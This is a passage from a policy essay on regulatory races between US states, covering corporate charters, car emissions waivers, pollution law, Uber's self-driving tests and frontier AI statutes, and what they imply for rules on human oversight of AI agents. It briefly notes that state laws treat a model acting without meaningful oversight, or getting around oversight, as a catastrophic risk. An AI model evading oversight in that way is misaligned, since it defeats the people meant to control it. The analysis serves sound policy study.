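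Delaware does better among new listings. Its share of initial public offerings (IPOs) in the same size class fell to 77 percent in 2025, then rose to 87 percent in the first half of 2026. By market value, its share in that half-year was only 7 percent, because SpaceX, valued at $1.77 trillion, listed as a Texas company. Foley & Lardner's *DExit One Year Later* puts Delaware's 2025 share lower, at 62 percent of all IPOs. The difference may be partly because Jetley and Mulford leave out smaller listings. Foley & Lardner also has an interest in how Texas fares against Delaware, since several of its partners worked on the Texas law.

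On the day of the court's ruling, the Delaware Office of the Governor said that "SB-21 is working" and cited the growth in new entities. That growth is weak evidence because about 70 percent of the entities formed in 2025 were limited liability companies, which SB 21 doesn't govern. The number of new corporations rose by 28 percent, but nothing in the figures shows that the act caused the increase.

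Most companies that have proposed leaving Delaware have a founder or another shareholder in control. Michael Dell held 78 percent of the votes when Dell Technologies moved to Texas in June 2026. Chekroun and colleagues expect the market to split, with widely held companies in Delaware and controlled ones in Nevada and Texas. This split fits Winter's theory, because no hostile bidder can remove a founder with 78 percent of the votes, and without that threat managers have more freedom to choose the law they like. FirstCash and ArcBest are exceptions to the pattern. Both moved to Texas in 2026, and neither had a shareholder with more than 15 percent.

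Some companies leave Delaware mainly to save money. Anderson (2026), in *The race for corporate America*, reports that Sonoma Pharmaceuticals, a small company based in Colorado, pays Delaware $200,000 a year and would pay Nevada $650.

### Whether companies running AI agents could do the same

Three conditions made the charter race possible: a company can move its registration to another state cheaply, the state of registration sets the corporate law that applies wherever the company does business, and that state earns money from the registration.

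A company that runs AI agents can reincorporate as cheaply as any other. But the move would change few of its duties to supervise those agents, because many AI laws apply based on where the system is used. The EU's AI Act, for instance, covers companies that put an AI system on the European market, wherever they are established. If a company that sells software to insurers moved its charter from Delaware to Nevada, it would still owe its French customers the same human oversight. It could avoid that duty only by giving up those customers, which favors the California effect over a race to the bottom.

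Directors' duties are an exception because they follow the charter. If shareholders suspect that a board ignored warnings about the company's agents, the law of the state of incorporation determines what records they can demand and whether they can sue. SB 21 has made informal messages harder for shareholders of Delaware companies to get. Rules on testing or training can also depend on where that work happens. A company can avoid those rules by moving the work, as with some self-driving tests, but this usually takes more than the filing and shareholder vote needed to reincorporate.

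Governments gain from hosting AI companies, mostly through jobs, investment and ordinary taxes. Texas already competes for corporations in this way, and a lawyer quoted by Anderson says it wants them to bring their operations, not just their registration. But loosening an AI law is a poor way to attract companies if the law covers any company with users in the state. All of them benefit from the looser rule, even those based elsewhere, so it gives none of them a reason to move.

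Differences in enforcement could bring back the Delaware effect even if every state had the same rule. Under EU data protection law, a company active in several member states deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it has its main establishment. If AI laws gave each company a home regulator in the same way, or if one state accepted another's audits, companies could choose a lenient enforcer.

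Investors would do less to check such a race than Winter expected them to do in corporate law. Shareholders bear most of the cost of bad corporate law, so they have reason to pay less for the shares. When an unsupervised agent wrongly rejects an insurance claim, the customer bears the loss, and the share price may rise because the company saves on wages. Investors will object only to the extent that the company loses money through lawsuits, fines or departing customers.

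## Car emissions and frontier AI laws: California's pull on other states

California's exhaust limits apply to cars sold in the state, so a carmaker can't escape them by reincorporating in Nevada. Over several decades, other states and the federal government adopted many of those limits. David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, named this pattern the California effect in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. He argued that some consumer and environmental rules had moved towards those of the strictest governments, the reverse of what Brandeis had described in corporate law.

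### How the car standards spread

The Clean Air Act generally bars US states from setting their own emission standards for new cars. Congress made an exception for California, which had begun controlling air pollution about ten years before the federal government. Judge Beryl Howell's opinion in *California v. U.S. Env’t Prot. Agency* (2026) quotes the only comment on this exception in the congressional debate. The speaker was convinced that the whole country would benefit from California's more advanced standards.

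California asks the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver for each new set of standards. The EPA has to grant it except in limited circumstances, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Attack* (2026), and has granted more than 75 under presidents of both parties. Section 177 of the Clean Air Act lets other states adopt California's standards in place of the federal ones. A carmaker therefore faces at most two sets of standards, however many states adopt California's.

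*A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* (Josephson, 2022) quotes Vogel's account of how California's car emission standards spread. In 1990 Congress raised the national standards to California's level and again let California go further. By 1994 twelve eastern states wanted to adopt California's newest standards, and Vogel expected these to become the basis for the next federal minimum.

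Standards can spread because other governments copy them or because companies sell the strict version everywhere. Building one version of a car is cheaper than building two, which helps standards spread in both ways, but in the 1970s and 1980s carmakers still often sold one version of a model in California and another in the other 49 states. The car standards probably spread more because governments copied them than because carmakers saved money by building one version.

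Warning labels are a better example of companies applying a rule everywhere. A 1986 California law requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects, with fines of up to $2,500 a day for each violation. Putting the label on every package can cost less than working out which packages will end up in California, so people in other states see the warnings too.

Anu Bradford set out five conditions for this in *The Brussels Effect* (2020), a book about the same process in the European Union, and Josephson applies them to California. The market has to be large enough that companies won't give it up. The government needs the expertise and staff to enforce its rules. Voters and lawmakers have to want strict rules. Companies must be unable to move what is regulated out of the government's reach, as shipowners do when they register ships in Liberia or Panama. Finally, making two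 versions of a product has to cost more than making only the strict one.

### Congress withdraws its consent

California needed federal permission for its car standards, a requirement that Bradford's conditions leave out. In May 2025 Congress voted to revoke three of the waivers that grant this permission, and President Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June. One waiver covered the state's zero-emission car rule and the other two covered trucks. Congress used the Congressional Review Act, a law for cancelling agency rules, although the Senate's parliamentarian and the Government Accountability Office had both concluded that it doesn't apply to waivers.

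California and ten other states sued on the day of the signing (Climate Litigation Database, *California v. United States*). The other ten had adopted one or more of the three rules under Section 177, so the revocations affected them too. At a hearing in February 2026, the judge said that some of the states' claims faced "a significant challenge" (Atkins, 2026, *Calif. EV Waiver Fight Faces 'Significant' Hurdles, Judge Says*). In July an appeals court was still considering which trade groups could join the suit.

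The EPA then sent Congress four older waivers in June 2026, including the 2009 waiver for California's first greenhouse gas standards for cars, and added two for ships and harbor craft in July. On 2 September Judge Howell ordered the agency to withdraw these submissions while the case continues. The EPA said it was considering an appeal, according to Inside Climate News' *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California’s Vehicle Pollution Standards*.

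The three revocations of 2025 remain in force unless a court overturns them. Legal Planet's *Judge Smacks Down EPA’s Attempt to Revoke Six of California’s Waivers* points out that judges may be more reluctant to strike down an act of Congress than an agency's decision. Shepardson (2026) reports in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* that the federal campaign, if it succeeds in full, will bar California indefinitely from regulating tailpipe emissions.

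Trade groups for carmakers and dealers asked to join the 2025 case on the federal government's side. A company that wants to build the same car for every state can get a single rule by meeting California's standard everywhere or by helping to abolish that standard, and it may prefer the second option because the remaining rule would be more lenient.

California needed no waiver for its AI law because no federal statute reserves AI regulation for the federal government. But several bills in Congress would override state AI laws.

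### A forecast for AI from 2022

Josephson estimated how likely three types of Californian AI rule were to make companies comply everywhere:

| Type of rule | Chance of spreading | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety features for models trained on Californians' personal data | About 80% | Developers can't separate out Californians' data |
| Safety features for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power | About 20% | Little public demand, and developers could offer a less-trained version |
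| Duties that depend on how risky a use is, as in the EU's AI Act | About 80% | Parts of the EU's law seemed likely to spread, and California would add to the pull |

These are one author's judgments. Josephson borrows a point from Anderljung and Siegmann, two researchers who studied the EU's law, that splitting a product early in development costs more than splitting it late. Using two sets of training data would mean training two models, which is very expensive. Offering a less-trained version costs little, because developers already save copies of a model during training.

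A rule that applied only to training inside California would have been easy to avoid. In 2022, for example, Google listed no data centers there but had two in Nevada and one in Oregon.

California later passed a law based on computing power, the type of regulation that Josephson thought least likely to spread. The political demand that seemed to be missing has since appeared in three states. The objection about less-trained versions is also weaker against this law, which uses computing power mainly to decide which companies must publish documents and report incidents. The law covers a company because it has trained a very large model, so selling Californians a smaller one wouldn't obviously free it from those duties.

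### Three laws with one set of definitions

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as modeled largely on the California and New York laws.

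All three laws cover frontier developers, which they define as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They place heavier duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The developer's location matters little, because the laws apply to any developer whose models people in the three states can use.

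When a frontier developer releases a new model, it has to publish a report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also publish and follow a framework, a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It sends the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, and has only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The laws differ mainly in these respects:

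| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine for most violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

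Because the three laws share definitions, a company can treat them as one. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat this almost word for word. A developer needs only one test for what counts as an incident, and reporting within 72 hours meets all three deadlines. It can write one framework for all three states, and Illinois's required audit will check it. A company also can't easily limit publication to one state, since anyone in Ohio can read a framework on its website.

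Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national compliance standard. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) considers the laws deliberately coordinated and expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. Both claims about compliance are predictions, because the New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027.

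Agreement among the states did not always mean stricter rules. Early versions of New York's RAISE Act included independent evaluations, whistleblower protection and coverage of some cheaper models, but lawmakers later removed them. The amended act follows California's law more closely, as the title of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* indicates, though New York kept its shorter reporting deadline. Copying California raises the standard in a state with no law, but may lower it in a state that had planned something stricter.

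It is also unclear how much of the agreement is due to California's market. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the agreement to governments and companies developing the rules together. Many of the same experts, campaign groups and AI companies helped draft the US bills and the EU's code of practice, and the bills' computing threshold comes from a 2023 order by President Biden. According to SB 53, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so the law needed little market power to make them continue. Illinois's audit requirement will be a better test, since California and New York left audits voluntary. Other states copying it, or developers still commissioning audits after a repeal, would be stronger evidence that one state's rule can change what companies do elsewhere.

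### What the laws require for the supervision of agents

These three state laws mostly govern transparency, incidents and audits rather than the supervision of individual agents. One kind of incident in their definition of catastrophic risk is a model carrying out, with "no meaningful human oversight", a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. This determines which dangers a developer must assess, but it doesn't require anyone to approve an agent's actions or watch it work. The developer's framework must also cover the risk that a model gets around oversight during internal use.

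Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under RAISE. California and Illinois define the term in nearly the same way. An insurer that uses AI agents to process claims could therefore dismiss every human reviewer without breaking any of the three laws. If the agents then wrongly rejected thousands of claims, the laws would not require the insurer to report it.

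An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS found no such duty in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York, so the states have agreed on rules that omit the requirement closest to human control over a running system.

The laws could still affect oversight indirectly, because each state can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. If a developer writes that a person must approve certain actions by agents inside the company, the state can enforce that promise. But the developer decides what to promise, and it can weaken the framework later as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The threat of a fine also gives it a reason to promise only what it is sure to do.

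### Why an approval rule may stay in one state

Suppose California required a person to approve every payment an agent makes. The company selling the agent could turn on approvals for Californian customers and leave them off for everyone else, without the developer having to train a second model. Vendors already vary such settings by customer, as Anthropic did with its Enterprise plan.

Companies have responded to strict rules both by changing their operations everywhere and by complying only where the rules apply. Google adjusted its operations worldwide to European data protection law because, as Bradford explains in a passage that Josephson quotes, it couldn't reliably tell which users the law protected. When an EU competition law forced Apple to allow rival app stores on iPhones in 2024, Apple allowed them in the EU but not in the US. It could tell where a phone was in use and change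 what the software allowed there without making a different phone.

A company saves money by applying a strict state's rule everywhere only if maintaining two versions would cost more than complying in the other states. If *F* is the yearly cost of maintaining two versions, *n* is the number of cases outside the strict state, and *a* is the extra cost of compliance per case, then *F* must be greater than *n* × *a*.

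In a made-up example, an insurer's AI agents handle a million claims a year, 12 percent of them from California. If California required a human check of each claim, at $2 a claim, extending the checks to the other 880,000 claims would cost $1.76 million a year. Maintaining a separate setting for California would cost only $100,000 a year, so the insurer would check only the Californian claims. If California instead required a detailed log of the agent's actions, at 5 cents a claim, extending the log to the other claims would cost $44,000 a year. That is less than maintaining two versions, so the insurer would log every claim. Rules that require a software feature should therefore spread more easily than rules that require people's time.

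Josephson's 80 percent estimate for rules like the EU's is probably too high for their oversight requirements, even if it is right for other parts. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but a company can assign staff to oversee European cases without doing the same elsewhere.

The wording of an approval rule could affect how easily companies can apply it in California alone. This is easy if the rule depends on the customer's billing address, but much harder if it protects every Californian affected by an agent's action. An agent working for a company in Nevada may pay a supplier in Los Angeles or reject a job applicant from San Diego, so the company would have to work out before each action who would be affected. Some companies would find it cheaper to require approval every time, as Google did with European data law, but others might stop using agents for such tasks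 or risk a fine.

Other states could also copy the rule, as they did with car emissions. Each new state would reduce *n* and make keeping two versions less worthwhile. But with human checks at $2 each, the insurer in the example would still save money by keeping two versions until the states with the rule accounted for 95 percent of its claims.

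## Rules that moved the race: US pollution law and self-driving tests

A race to the bottom can continue despite a minimum standard. An insurer that pays for human checks only on its Californian claims obeys California's rule and saves money everywhere else. States or companies that can no longer compete on the conduct a rule covers may compete on something it leaves out. They may also move the activity to a place without the rule, much as employers can shift work into sectors exempt from a minimum wage. US pollution law started a long argument about whether states respond to federal minimums by loosening their other laws, and Uber's self-driving tests show how quickly a company can move its activity elsewhere.

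### Why competition between states might be harmless

Congress has set national minimums for air and water quality since the 1970s, partly in the belief that states would otherwise attract factories by tolerating pollution. Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, challenged that belief in 1992. In *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (Revesz, 1997), he restated his argument in four steps and answered his critics.

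Revesz first compares states to shops. A factory that settles in a state must pay its taxes and follow its rules, so the state is in effect selling the right to locate there. People usually welcome competition that lowers the price of a good, and Revesz asks why this good should be different. One difference is that a state can damage its residents' health for years without going bankrupt. Revesz accepts this but calls it a failure of state politics that could happen even if no factory ever moved.

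The next step relies on a 1988 economic model. Oates and Schwab, in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions*, imagine local governments that each choose a tax on capital, such as factories and machines, and a limit on pollution. More capital makes workers more productive and raises their wages, but attracting it may require lower taxes or dirtier air. Revesz lists the model's main assumptions in a companion essay, *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* (1997):

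- Capital moves freely to wherever it earns the most after tax, while workers stay where they are.
- Residents have identical tastes and skills, all have jobs, and work where they live.
- Every state makes the same product and sells it in one national market.
- No pollution crosses a state border.

Suppose a state has capital *k* per worker and permits emissions *a* per worker, and together these produce output *f*(*k*, *a*). Investors can earn a return *r* elsewhere, and no single state is big enough to change *r*. Investors in the state must therefore receive *r* × *k*, so its residents keep *f*(*k*, *a*) − *r* × *k* in wages and tax revenue.

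Investors earn a return of *r* wherever they go, so residents gain from more capital until the last unit adds exactly *r* to output. Investors will bring in that amount if the state charges them only for the services they use, such as police and fire protection, so the best tax beyond that charge is zero. Residents also gain from permitting more pollution until the extra output is worth no more to them than the clean air they lose. Their choice is also best for the country, because nobody outside the state breathes the pollution and investors earn the same return elsewhere.

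In a hypothetical state, one more ton of emissions would do $30 of damage to each resident. The state allows the extra ton if it would raise wages by $40 per resident, but not if it would raise them by $20. A neighboring state's pollution limit doesn't change either decision. In the game between two firms that sell agents, by contrast, when one firm cut supervision, its rival's profit fell from 10 to 3. Whether states race to the bottom therefore depends largely on whether they are more like sellers in a big market or like those two firms.

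### When the rules come out wrong

In his third step, Revesz concedes that competition can produce bad rules, but he argues that they may be too strict as well as too lax. Suppose the state taxes factories by more than their services cost, and an extra ton of pollution would bring in $15 of this surplus tax per resident. If the ton raises wages by only $20, the state still gains $35, so it permits the ton despite the $30 of damage. The country as a whole loses, because another state would have collected most of the $15.

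If the state instead subsidizes factories, and the extra ton costs it $15 per resident in subsidies, it allows too little pollution. A ton that raises wages by $40 is now worth only $25 to the state, so the state refuses it even though the wage gain exceeds the damage. Revesz found no agreement among economists on whether states tax or subsidize capital on average.

A company that many states want can also use its bargaining power to get a rule that is too lax, and a state that companies can't easily do without can use its own to impose one that is too strict. A federal minimum corrects only rules that are too lax. Revesz argues that Congress would need to set a maximum to correct those that are too strict.

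This is a good objection to assuming that every federal minimum helps, but it doesn't show that the two errors are equally common. Revesz offers little evidence of the direction himself, though he demands it from his opponents.

### From pollution rules to safety rules and taxes

The fourth step of the argument matters most for how to write a minimum standard. Revesz imagines two states that are equally attractive to industry:

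| | Pollution rules | Worker safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | Lax | Strict |
| State 2 | Strict | Lax |

Congress then requires strict pollution rules everywhere. Costs rise in State 1 but not in State 2, so factories start moving to State 2. State 1 can keep some of them by loosening its worker safety rules. If Congress also sets a minimum for worker safety, states can compete through consumer protection or the rules on lawsuits. After that, they can compete by cutting taxes, which leaves less money for public services. Revesz concludes that only a federal takeover of all regulation and taxation would end such a race.

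That conclusion is too strong. Revesz himself accepts that a minimum is still worth having if the pollution it prevents would have done more harm than the loosening that follows. States also can't freely swap one rule for another. Looser safety rules are worth a lot to a factory with thousands of workers but very little to a highly automated refinery, so State 1 may have no way to make up for the cost of the refinery's new filters.

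The argument also requires companies to move in response to pollution rules, and the evidence suggests that few do. Saleska and Engel (1998), in *Facts Are Stubborn Things*, cite a study by Timothy Bartik of where companies build new plants. If a state with average limits on soot and dust tightened them enough to join the strictest third of states, it would lose at most 3.3 percent of its new plants. It would lose 30 to 40 percent after an equally large rise in union membership. A state would therefore have few plants to win back after a federal pollution minimum, though a modest concession on labor law might be enough to win them back.

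Daniel Esty, a Yale law professor, thinks it would be better if states competed less over pollution rules and more in fields where people can compare costs and benefits more easily, because pollution policy is technical and some of the damage is permanent. Revesz replies that uncertainty about costs can make a race either more or less harmful. Revesz is right in theory, but Esty has a practical point, since voters can see the cost of a tax break in the state budget, while the harm from a looser limit on a chemical may take decades to appear.

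Revesz gives no case in which a state loosened worker safety because of a federal pollution rule. His fourth step describes something that could happen. His smokestack figures concern a different problem, though readers might take them as proof of that step.

### Tall smokestacks

The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited how much of certain pollutants the air could contain and required each state to write a plan for meeting the limits. A tall smokestack helps meet the limits without reducing emissions, because the wind carries the smoke away before it reaches the ground. At least fifteen states wrote plans that let a plant emit more if its stack was taller.

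According to figures Revesz cites, the United States had two smokestacks above 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985, 23 of them taller than 1,000 feet. He explains that the Act gave companies a new reason to build them. Before 1970 a company gained little by keeping smoke away from its neighbors, but afterwards a taller stack let it spend less on reducing emissions. Utilities were also building larger power plants in those years, so the Act may not account for the whole increase. The state plans are better evidence because they explicitly rewarded height.

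The tall stacks moved pollution across state borders, but they don't show that states had switched from competing on pollution to competing on something else. Even if no company had ever considered moving, a state would still have gained by sending its smoke next door, and its neighbors would have suffered. The remedy is also different, because Congress can limit the pollution that leaves a state, or the height of stacks, without setting a minimum standard for air quality inside the state. It regulated stack heights through amendments in 1977, although Revesz still considered tall stacks a problem twenty years later.

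Congress also barred states from sending too much pollution to their neighbors, but the Environmental Protection Agency interpreted the ban narrowly. In one dispute, Kentucky lost a complaint about a utility just across the border in Indiana, which had no pollution controls and used up almost half of the pollution allowed in parts of Kentucky. The Indiana utility emitted 6 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million units of heat, while a Kentucky utility had spent $138 million on equipment to cut its emissions to 1.2 pounds.

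Tall smokestacks are an early case of compliance targeting. The pollution limits applied to the air near the ground, so companies and states improved that air without reducing emissions much.

### What the critics answered

Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, separates two claims that people call a "race to the bottom", that competition loosens rules and that the result is bad. Revesz generally expects looser rules but thinks them efficient. Swire also expects looser rules, but often thinks them harmful because the model leaves out three things that make pollution hard to regulate: officials can't work out the costs and benefits of every decision perfectly and at once, pollution crosses borders, and factory owners have more influence on state officials than the many residents who each suffer a little from dirty air.

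Revesz replies that industry may have just as much influence in Congress. Swire admits that he hasn't compared state and federal government in detail, so his argument is a better reason to distrust state rules than to trust federal ones.

Joshua Sarnoff, a law professor and former government lawyer, argues in *The Continuing Imperative (But Only from a National Perspective) for Federal Environmental Protection* (1997) that a rule tailored to one state's residents ignores people elsewhere who care how that state treats its air and its citizens. Revesz doubts that many people would pay much to slightly reduce a stranger's risk of cancer, and adds that they might care more about the stranger's job. In a short rejoinder, Sarnoff answers that small amounts add up across the country. He also accepts that his reasoning would justify federal maximums if the public cared more about jobs. No study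 of where factories move could settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

Kirsten Engel, another law professor, looked for evidence of the race itself by surveying state regulators and others with influence over pollution rules. Nearly a third of the regulators said that their state had changed a standard because another state's was less strict, and somewhat fewer said that it had done so because another state's was stricter. A substantial minority of states had relaxed rules to attract industry. Since companies hardly respond to such rules, Engel concluded that these states were giving up clean air and water for almost nothing in return.

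Revesz objects that the original rules may have been too strict, in which case relaxing them did some good. Saleska and Engel tested this by scoring each state on how willing its regulators were to relax, drop or not enforce standards for the sake of industry. If the old rules had been too strict, the more willing states should have had stronger economies. Those states had clearly worse water quality, with a correlation of about −0.5, but no detectable advantage in jobs, income or output. Their growth was weaker in two industries, one of which was durable goods manufacturing.

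The result counts against Revesz's objection, but not decisively. A state whose factories are closing may relax its rules because its economy is weak, which would hide any benefit from relaxing them. At most four regulators answered for each state, so one person's memory could change a score. Saleska and Engel don't claim to have found a prisoner's dilemma, since that would require companies to move in response to the rules. They suggest that officials have their own reasons to be seen attracting industry, even when the state gains nothing.

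Later studies of whether states follow each other downward had mixed results. Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet (2002) found that states tightened their pollution rules when neighbors with strict rules tightened theirs, but that changes in lax states had little effect. Neal Woods (2006) found the opposite pattern in the enforcement of coal mining rules, where states responded to their competitors mainly when their own enforcement was stricter than their competitors'. David Konisky (2007) found that states' enforcement of federal pollution laws followed that of their competitors in both directions. These studies make it hard to argue that states ignore each other, as they do in the model by Oates and Schwab, but they don't support a general race to the bottom. All three cover years when federal minimums were already in force, so they can't show what states would have done without those minimums.

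A federal minimum may even discourage some states from adopting stricter rules. Adler argues in *When Is Two a Crowd?* that a state is less likely to write its own rules once a federal minimum exists, even if its voters later want more protection than the minimum gives. The minimum would then act as a ceiling, even without a law forbidding stricter rules. Adler says the history of wetland protection is consistent with this idea but doesn't prove it.

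### Uber moves its tests to Arizona

On 14 December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco. California required companies to get a permit before testing such cars on public roads, and 20 companies had one. Uber argued it didn't need a permit because a person sat behind the wheel and monitored the car. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles disagreed and a week later revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars. It also invited Uber to apply for a permit and said the process could take less than three days.

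Uber loaded the cars onto a truck and sent them to Arizona the next day. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, publicly welcomed them and accused California of holding back innovation with regulation. In 2015 Ducey had ordered state agencies to support self-driving tests. Arizona required no special permit for tests with a person behind the wheel, and companies did not have to file the yearly reports California required on how often people had to take over from the software.

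At first Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other kept track of the software and recorded events for the engineers. In the fall of 2017 Uber removed the second person, and the operator behind the wheel took over the recording.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in November 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never recognized her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator was watching a video on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

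The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber could have used the cameras inside its cars to check whether operators were using their phones, but it rarely did. The NTSB found that removing the second person had made this lack of supervision more harmful. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg, who was impaired by drugs, had crossed outside a crosswalk and that Arizona's transport department had overseen the tests too little.

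Eight days after the crash, Ducey suspended Uber's tests in Arizona. When Uber returned to public roads in Pittsburgh that December, it again put two people in each car. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation.

### What the move to Arizona can and can't explain

Uber clearly moved cars because of California's rule, and Arizona's governor clearly used lighter regulation to attract the company. It is much less certain that the move led to Herzberg's death.

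California's rule required only one trained person behind the wheel. Uber could have removed the second person in California too, and the permit would not have stopped the operator from watching her phone. Uber got a California permit in March 2017 and resumed testing there, so the rule didn't keep it out permanently. Emails the *Guardian* published in 2018 suggest Uber had begun testing in Phoenix in August 2016, four months before California revoked the registrations. It might have expanded in Arizona anyway, for the dry weather and wide roads.

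Uber also made the two changes months apart, moving the cars in December 2016 and cutting the crews in the fall of 2017. It was competing with Waymo and others to develop self-driving cars, so it had a motive to save on staff, but the NTSB's findings don't establish that rivals' staffing influenced the decision to cut crews. No one can know whether a second person would have noticed Herzberg in time, although that person might well have told the operator to put her phone away.

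A stronger test would compare several companies' staffing and crash rates in both states before and after the move, but this case involves only one company and one death. The crash is better evidence about supervision. Uber had a person in place whose whole job was to intervene, but she didn't because nobody made sure she was watching.

### Counting approvals of an agent's actions

A minimum standard for AI agents could fail in the way Revesz describes. Suppose a law requires a person to approve every payment an agent makes, and two companies each process 1,000 payments a day. If the first company's reviewers spend three minutes on each payment, it needs 50 hours of their time a day, which costs $1,500 at $30 an hour. If the second company's reviewers spend 20 seconds, it needs less than six hours and pays about $167. Both companies record 1,000 approvals, but the second saves over $1,300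 a day, which gives the first a reason to rush its reviewers too.

The law would have stopped companies from competing over whether a person approves each payment, but they could still have competed by giving reviewers more work. They could also have saved money by hiring people who don't understand the payments, or by discouraging reviewers from stopping an agent when that would delay a customer. Uber's remaining operator likewise took on extra work after the company removed her colleague. A rule requiring two people in each car would have prevented the removal, but it wouldn't have made Uber check its camera recordings.

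Revesz would expect each added requirement to shift the competition to something else the rules don't cover. This is less of a problem for a rule about agents than for a federal system in which states can trade pollution against taxes. Workload, training and authority all affect whether a reviewer catches a bad payment, so a regulator could test for that directly by planting bad requests, like the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its testers. A company that rushes its reviewers would fail the test, unless it had taught them to recognize the planted requests. The regulator would still need some rules about authority, because a reviewer may spot a bad payment but lack the power to stop it.

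After the crash, the NTSB recommended that Arizona make companies apply before testing and explain how they would deal with inattentive operators. A similar requirement for AI agents would make a company say how many actions each reviewer handles, how it trains reviewers and what happens when a reviewer objects. The company could still choose inexpensive practices unless the regulator had the power to refuse them.

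Moving to another place is easier with agents than with cars. A company can test a less supervised agent on customers in a state that has no rule, without shipping anything. It can also keep its current customers and hire cheaper reviewers abroad. That may do no harm if the reviewers are competent and have enough time, but inspectors will find it harder to visit them. A rule that applies whenever an agent's actions affect people in the state would still cover reviewers abroad, but not trials on people elsewhere, who would bear the risk as the residents of Tempe did.

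## The Fair Labor Standards Act: a national minimum for wages and hours

A national rule leaves a company fewer places to move its business. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 was the first lasting national rule on wages and hours in the US. In the industries it covered, it set a minimum wage of 25 cents an hour, required extra pay after 44 hours a week and banned most child labor. Its supporters said openly that they wanted to stop a race to the bottom. Its opponents replied, with some evidence, that northern companies wanted to ruin southern ones.

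### States that feared their neighbors

In the early twentieth century, states made most labor law. By 1918 every state had some limit on child labor, so competition had not eliminated protection. But when reformers asked for stricter limits, manufacturers objected that they would lose business to states with looser ones. In 1916 Congress tried to settle the matter by barring from interstate trade the products of any factory that had recently employed children under 14, or had worked children of 14 or 15 at night or for more than eight hours a day. A father with two sons in a cotton mill in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued to block the ban.

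In *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), the government's lawyers told the US Supreme Court that states had repealed good laws, and defeated or postponed others, only because legislators thought their industries couldn't withstand the competition. The lawyers doubted that child labor was cheaper, but argued that this made little difference because manufacturers believed it was and pressed the point on state legislatures. Engel's later survey of pollution regulators similarly found that states relaxed rules for companies that seldom moved. The lawyers added that a state couldn't protect itself by refusing goods that children had made elsewhere, because its own mills would still have to compete with those goods in every other state and in export markets.

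The Court struck down the law by five votes to four, holding that manufacturing was not interstate commerce and that Congress had no general power to even out the advantages states gained from their local laws. Congress passed a second child labor law in 1919, and the Court struck it down in 1922.

States could still set minimum wages, and from 1912 some did, mostly for women and minors. In *Causes and consequences of American minimum wage legislation, 1911-1947*, Seltzer (1995) examined 28 state laws from before 1938 and found that most had little effect. Typically, the minimum was lower than the wage employers already paid, the penalties were trivial, or nobody enforced the law. Seltzer argues that voters liked the principle of a minimum wage but didn't check whether it worked, while big business opposed only laws that would work. A legislature could satisfy both with an ineffective law.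 This explanation doesn't depend on competition between states, so the weakness of the early laws is poor evidence for a race to the bottom. The Supreme Court weakened these laws further in 1923 by ruling minimum wages unconstitutional, a position it held until 1937.

### The industry codes and their collapse

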